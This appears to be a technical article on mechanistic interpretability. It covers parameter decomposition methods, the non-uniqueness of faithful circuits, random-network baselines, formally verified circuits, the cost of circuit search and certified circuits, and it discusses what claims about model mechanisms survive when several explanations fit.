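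A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so VPD looks for a split in which the model needs few parts for each token. A second network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. During training, VPD multiplies the part by a number between $g$ and 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should hardly change, whichever numbers VPD uses within these ranges.

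Nobody can test every combination, so VPD tries random ones and also searches for the one that does the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes VPD's predecessor, relied on random combinations and tested only small models. The search for the most damaging combination matters because parts can cancel out. If one part adds 3 points to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing. A test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts at once would therefore miss both, but removing only one would show that it affects the score.

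Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split up a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. Allowing more parts did not increase the number it used, whereas transcoders given more learned features mostly used them. Some parts span several attention heads. For example, one pair directs attention to recent words in several heads at once, and analyzing each head separately would divide up this function.

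With only the important parts in place, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training.

### Six parts or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a 58.6 per cent probability of following "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts responsible for this prediction in two ways.

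| Search method | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability after a search for the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all other parts at once | 6 | 89.5% | under 0.05% |
| Also test damaging combinations | 150 | 100% | 44.3% |

The six parts form two clear routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The six parts predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, but they aren't the whole explanation. Restoring a damaging combination of the other parts almost eliminates that prediction, because the six parts can't suppress competing predictions from the rest of the model.

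Steering by swapping circuits also found six parts in a search on "The prince lost his crown". With only those parts in place, the model continued the princess sentence with "his". This suggests that the model uses the male pronoun unless something signals a woman.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because standard tests of faithfulness replace everything outside a circuit at once. Their own test has limits too. A longer search for damaging combinations makes VPD's account of the model fail completely, and a strong enough search can make even a correct account fail by exploiting noise in unused parts. Nobody yet knows how strong the test should be. The 150-part graph shows how strongly parts influence one another but not the full calculation, so it can't produce the answer without the model.

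Bushnaq and colleagues also used VPD to edit the model by hand. By changing one part's output, they made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. They had chosen an easy case, and retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, but the edit worked as the part's label predicted.

### Parameter decomposition in larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a different method, ASPD, to larger models. ASPD learns features of the model's activity and parts of its parameters together, and each feature switches one part on or off. Training compares the parts' combined output with the original matrix's output rather than with the model's final predictions, which makes the method easier to use in deep models.

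Cao and colleagues split only one matrix of the largest model, Qwen3 8B. To test whether parts had a coherent meaning, they showed a language model five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model (one matrix each) | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
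| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature in Qwen3 8B. With ASPD, the damage was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. With VPD, the damage was slightly less concentrated than when they removed random parts. The comparison may understate how well VPD works, because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to split a whole model at once.

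GPT-2 small was the largest model that Cao and colleagues split completely, with 442,368 available parts across 72 matrices. They found parts that match several roles in the name circuit, including parts of a duplicate-token head and an induction head that feed into an S-inhibition head. Removing one pair of parts from that S-inhibition head largely stopped it attending to the repeated name. Some parts were less specific than the task requires, such as one for any word after a name instead of the word after "John".

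In these models, ASPD's parts are easier to label and edit than VPD's, but Cao and colleagues left out the training that makes unused parts safe to remove in any combination. A set of ASPD parts that seems to explain an answer could therefore fail the way the six parts behind "her" did.

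## Small networks whose every circuit can be listed

A harder test showed the weakness of the six parts behind "her", but nobody knows how many other sets of parts would pass it. An explanation is identifiable only if the alternatives fail, and a real language model has far too many alternatives to check. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different circuits. A network with six components can form only 64, so a researcher can test them all and count how many explain the network perfectly.

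### Sixteen perfect circuits out of 64

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network of this size. It has six components and takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its final step outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2$ |
| 2 and 3 | $x_1$ each |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the two inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
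| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do 4 and 5, so the network always outputs $x_2$. The researcher runs a circuit alone by setting every component outside it to 0.

A circuit can match the network on all four possible inputs in two ways. It can include component 1, along with both or neither of 2 and 3, and both or neither of 4 and 5. Or it can leave out component 1 and include exactly one component from each pair, because $x_1$ and whether it differs from $x_2$ are enough to determine $x_2$. Each way gives four circuits. Adding component 6 to any of them changes nothing, so 16 of the 64 circuits are perfectly faithful. Some share no components, such as the circuit with only component 1 and the circuit with only components 2 and 4.

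Researchers usually prefer the smaller of two faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four definitions of a "minimal" circuit, and the last column shows how many circuits in this network meet each one.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
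| Subset-minimal | no smaller part of it is faithful | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit anywhere is smaller | 1 |

The circuit of components 1 to 5 shows how weak local minimality is. It is locally minimal by Hadad and colleagues' definition, since removing any one of the five changes the output, although they present it only as quasi-minimal. But removing components 2 to 5 together leaves component 1, which works perfectly by itself.

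Only the strictest requirement singles out one circuit here, and it won't always do so. For example, the network with two snow detectors and a mountain detector has two smallest faithful circuits, which differ only in which snow detector they include.

### From circuit to meaning, or from meaning to circuit

A faithful circuit still needs an interpretation. The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit and then works out what its components compute. The "what-then-where" strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for components that carry out its steps. Either strategy can produce several perfect answers.

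Take a network for exclusive-or, the function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Hadad and colleagues write it with two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first neuron is 1 only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, and the second is 1 only when $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1. Someone could describe the final step as either OR or another exclusive-or. The two descriptions disagree only when both neurons are 1, which no input causes. A researcher could force both neurons to 1, but the output would then be 2, which is not a truth value.

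Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the six-component network. One copies $x_2$. The other records $x_1$ and whether the inputs differ, then combines the two. Activation patching can test whether the output changes as each algorithm predicts. If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, and the researcher changes component 2 from 0 to 1, the second algorithm has two 1s to combine, so it predicts an output of 0. In the network, components 1, 2, 4 and 5 are now 1. That is an even number of components, so the output is 0, as predicted.

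The second algorithm passes every such test when its steps are assigned to any of four pairs of components: 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, or 3 and 5. The copying algorithm passes every test when it is assigned to component 1. A perfect score therefore isn't enough to determine which algorithm the network uses or which components carry it out.

Hadad and colleagues built these duplicates in on purpose, so the example can't show whether training produces anything similar. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this by exhaustively searching tiny networks trained on logic functions such as exclusive-or, working both from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could be located in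 several places. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers selected for both faithfulness and minimality.

Such small tasks make coincidences likely. There are only 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, so an arbitrary circuit has a fair chance of computing the right one. A language model has many more possible inputs, which should rule out more circuits, but it also contains vastly more circuits.

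### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for a similar failure, in which a method finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. Earlier work found such cases in networks with random parameters, using learned features, circuit searches and tests of whole algorithms.

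The proposed safeguard is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies, the result for the trained network has the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the trained network.

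The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers like those that predict an athlete's sport from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But the results for each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

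Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the final layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added or preserved some geographical information.

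A randomised network is harder to beat than chance because it still preserves some information about its input. Reviews that contain "wonderful" tend to be positive, and random layers scramble that clue without destroying it. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for anyone who wants to know what the network learned to compute. But beating random copies is weak evidence for an explanation. All 16 perfect circuits in the six-component network could pass such a test, so it wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

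### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation like any other statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The average error of explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

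Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen collection $\mu$, such as "what would the output be if this neuron were zero?" The true answer for the network is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between them. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared irrelevant. If several tie, the researcher should report them all.

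Several explanations can fit equally well for two main reasons, which need different remedies. With probes and other methods that only observe the network, the data may constrain the explanations too little, so it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With ablation and circuit searches, the network itself may contain several pathways that can each produce the behavior alone, so the remedy is to ask more questions about interventions.

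The paper proves that this remedy works in a very small case. Units A and B both copy a single input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. As with the two snow detectors, either unit is enough for a faithful circuit, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both units remains.

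In the six-component network, the same remedy eliminates every faithful circuit except components 1 to 5, with or without component 6. Changing any of components 1 to 5 changes the output, and a circuit that leaves one out can't predict that change. The result is essentially unique, but it is nearly the whole network and no longer gives the simple account in which component 1 copies $x_2$.

In larger networks, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will separate the pathways. The framework also makes the choice of questions visible but doesn't prevent researchers from choosing ones that favour a particular explanation.

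### Proving that a circuit stays faithful

Every test so far uses a finite list of inputs, and a circuit that passes could fail on an input just outside the list. Hadad and colleagues prove faithfulness for every input in a region. They require that

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the network, $\delta$ is the permitted difference, and $Z$ is the region. For an image, the region contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original's by no more than a small amount.

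To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A program called a verifier then calculates how far apart the two outputs could get anywhere in the region. The search works through the components as ACDC works through edges, but it removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the requirement without it.

Hadad and colleagues compared these circuits with ones found by the same search when it checked only the original images. Sizes are averages.

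| Task of the network | Components | Size when checked on images only | Share of those faithful across the region | Size with proof | Time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Sorting small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
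| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits with proofs were faithful across the region in every case, and only slightly larger than those from the ordinary search. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on tiny changes to the images used to find them.

The guarantee for each circuit covers only three test images and slight variations on them. In the digit network, allowing pixels to vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average circuit size from about 16 of the 31 neurons to 29, so a circuit proven to work on more inputs may be hardly simpler than the full network. The proof also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since all 16 perfect circuits in the six-component network would pass verification.

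A further guarantee covers replacement values, the weak point of many faithfulness scores. The verifier checks the circuit against every set of values that inputs in the region could give the excluded components, instead of setting those components to zero or to their averages. Depending on the network, 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found using averages passed this check.

Combining the two guarantees can also help the search find small circuits. Trying each component once is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The six-component network violates this condition because component 1 is perfect alone but wrong when combined with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test always meets the condition, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. A network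 can violate that assumption, as in Grant and colleagues' example of two neurons whose activations stay inside a circle.

### The cost of finding a smallest circuit

Even a network with 72 filters has about 5 × 10²¹ possible circuits, too many to test them all. The number of tests a search needs depends on the kind of minimality it aims for. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which a binary search can find with about 7 faithfulness tests in a network of that size. Trying each filter once takes 72 tests, and repeating the process until the circuit is locally minimal could take up to 2,628. A quasi-minimal circuit takes the fewest tests to find but is the least informative, because it may contain just one component that matters.

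To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest group that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the snow-detector network, the mountain detector is one blocking set and the two snow detectors together are another, so the smallest circuit needs the mountain detector and either snow detector. The blocking sets are more informative than the circuit here because they show that either snow detector can replace the other.

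In the digit network, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, checking at most 4,991 candidates. Even an incomplete list of these sets gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits from the simpler search matched this bound, which proves that they were as small as possible.

No such shortcut works for every network. Complexity theorists have proved that basic questions about finding circuits are infeasible to answer in the worst case, even approximately. A single exact check by a verifier can also be infeasible because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues stopped each such check after 45 seconds, and 1 to 5 per cent of their robustness checks ended without an answer.

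Worst-case results don't rule out fast methods for the networks that training produces. But they do mean that a small circuit found by a quick search usually hasn't been shown to be the smallest. Even if it were, a network with interchangeable parts would contain other circuits of the same size that do the same job.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee instead that a few changes to the examples used to find a circuit won't change its contents. Their method works with any circuit search and can handle much larger models, including GPT-2 small, because it doesn't need a verifier.

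The method repeats the search on many random selections of the examples and counts how often the search includes each component. The circuit includes a component if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold $\tau$, and excludes it if the share that leave it out is above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains, and the circuit also excludes the component.

Suppose each selection drops every example with probability $p$, and someone changes $r$ examples. A selection that drops all the changed examples is unaffected, which happens with probability $p^r$. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ is sure to keep a majority if

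$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers any 5 additions, deletions or substitutions. A threshold just below 1 would raise this only to 6.

Anani and colleagues also report that stable circuits had up to 56 per cent higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, with up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. On language tasks, including the name task, stable circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer edges without losing accuracy. Ordinary searches evidently include many components that depend on the particular examples used.

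However, a stable answer may not be the only one. In the snow-detector network, if a search like ACDC used a fixed testing order, its circuit would be certified even though it omits the spare detector. If the choice of detector varied from one selection to the next, the method might abstain on both, and the certified circuit would contain no snow detector.

### When several explanations fit

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the realist view that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. A network might use one particular algorithm even if current tests can't identify it, so non-uniqueness doesn't refute this view. But a realist who names the algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others, which makes identifiability especially important on this view.

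Another reply is that several explanations can be true at once because they describe different levels. For example, "the network outputs $x_2$" and "component 1 carries $x_2$" are compatible. The circuits {1} and {2, 4} are harder to reconcile because they describe the same level. Both are sufficient, but treating {1} as the whole mechanism implies that removing component 2 changes nothing, and treating {2, 4} as the whole mechanism implies the same about component 1. Both predictions are wrong, so both explanations can be true only if neither is taken as the whole mechanism.

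Pragmatists hold that an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but says that a result that looks useful still needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate of its uncertainty. On this view, whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for.

A measured effect remains valid even when many circuits fit the model. If ablating a layer lowers the score of "Seattle" by 2 points under a stated replacement, that drop has one correct value. It does not follow that the fact is stored in that layer, because other pathways may suffice. The results of edits are also valid when researchers measure them directly. Removing three filters corrected the "ballpoint pen" mistake in ResNet-50, whether or not those filters were the only possible explanation for it.

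Predictions are safe when all the surviving explanations agree on them. The mountain detector is in every faithful circuit of its network, so we can safely call it necessary. Predictions about new inputs are riskier, as with Drori's pronoun circuits when both people had the same gender.

Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support with a single circuit. Removing one sufficient circuit doesn't show that a model has lost an ability, because another may take over. Likewise, suppose a bank finds a faithful circuit for its lending model that doesn't use an applicant's sex. This doesn't show that the model ignores sex, because an equally faithful circuit might use it. The bank would have to rule out every such circuit, or change the applicant's sex in the input and see whether the decision changes.
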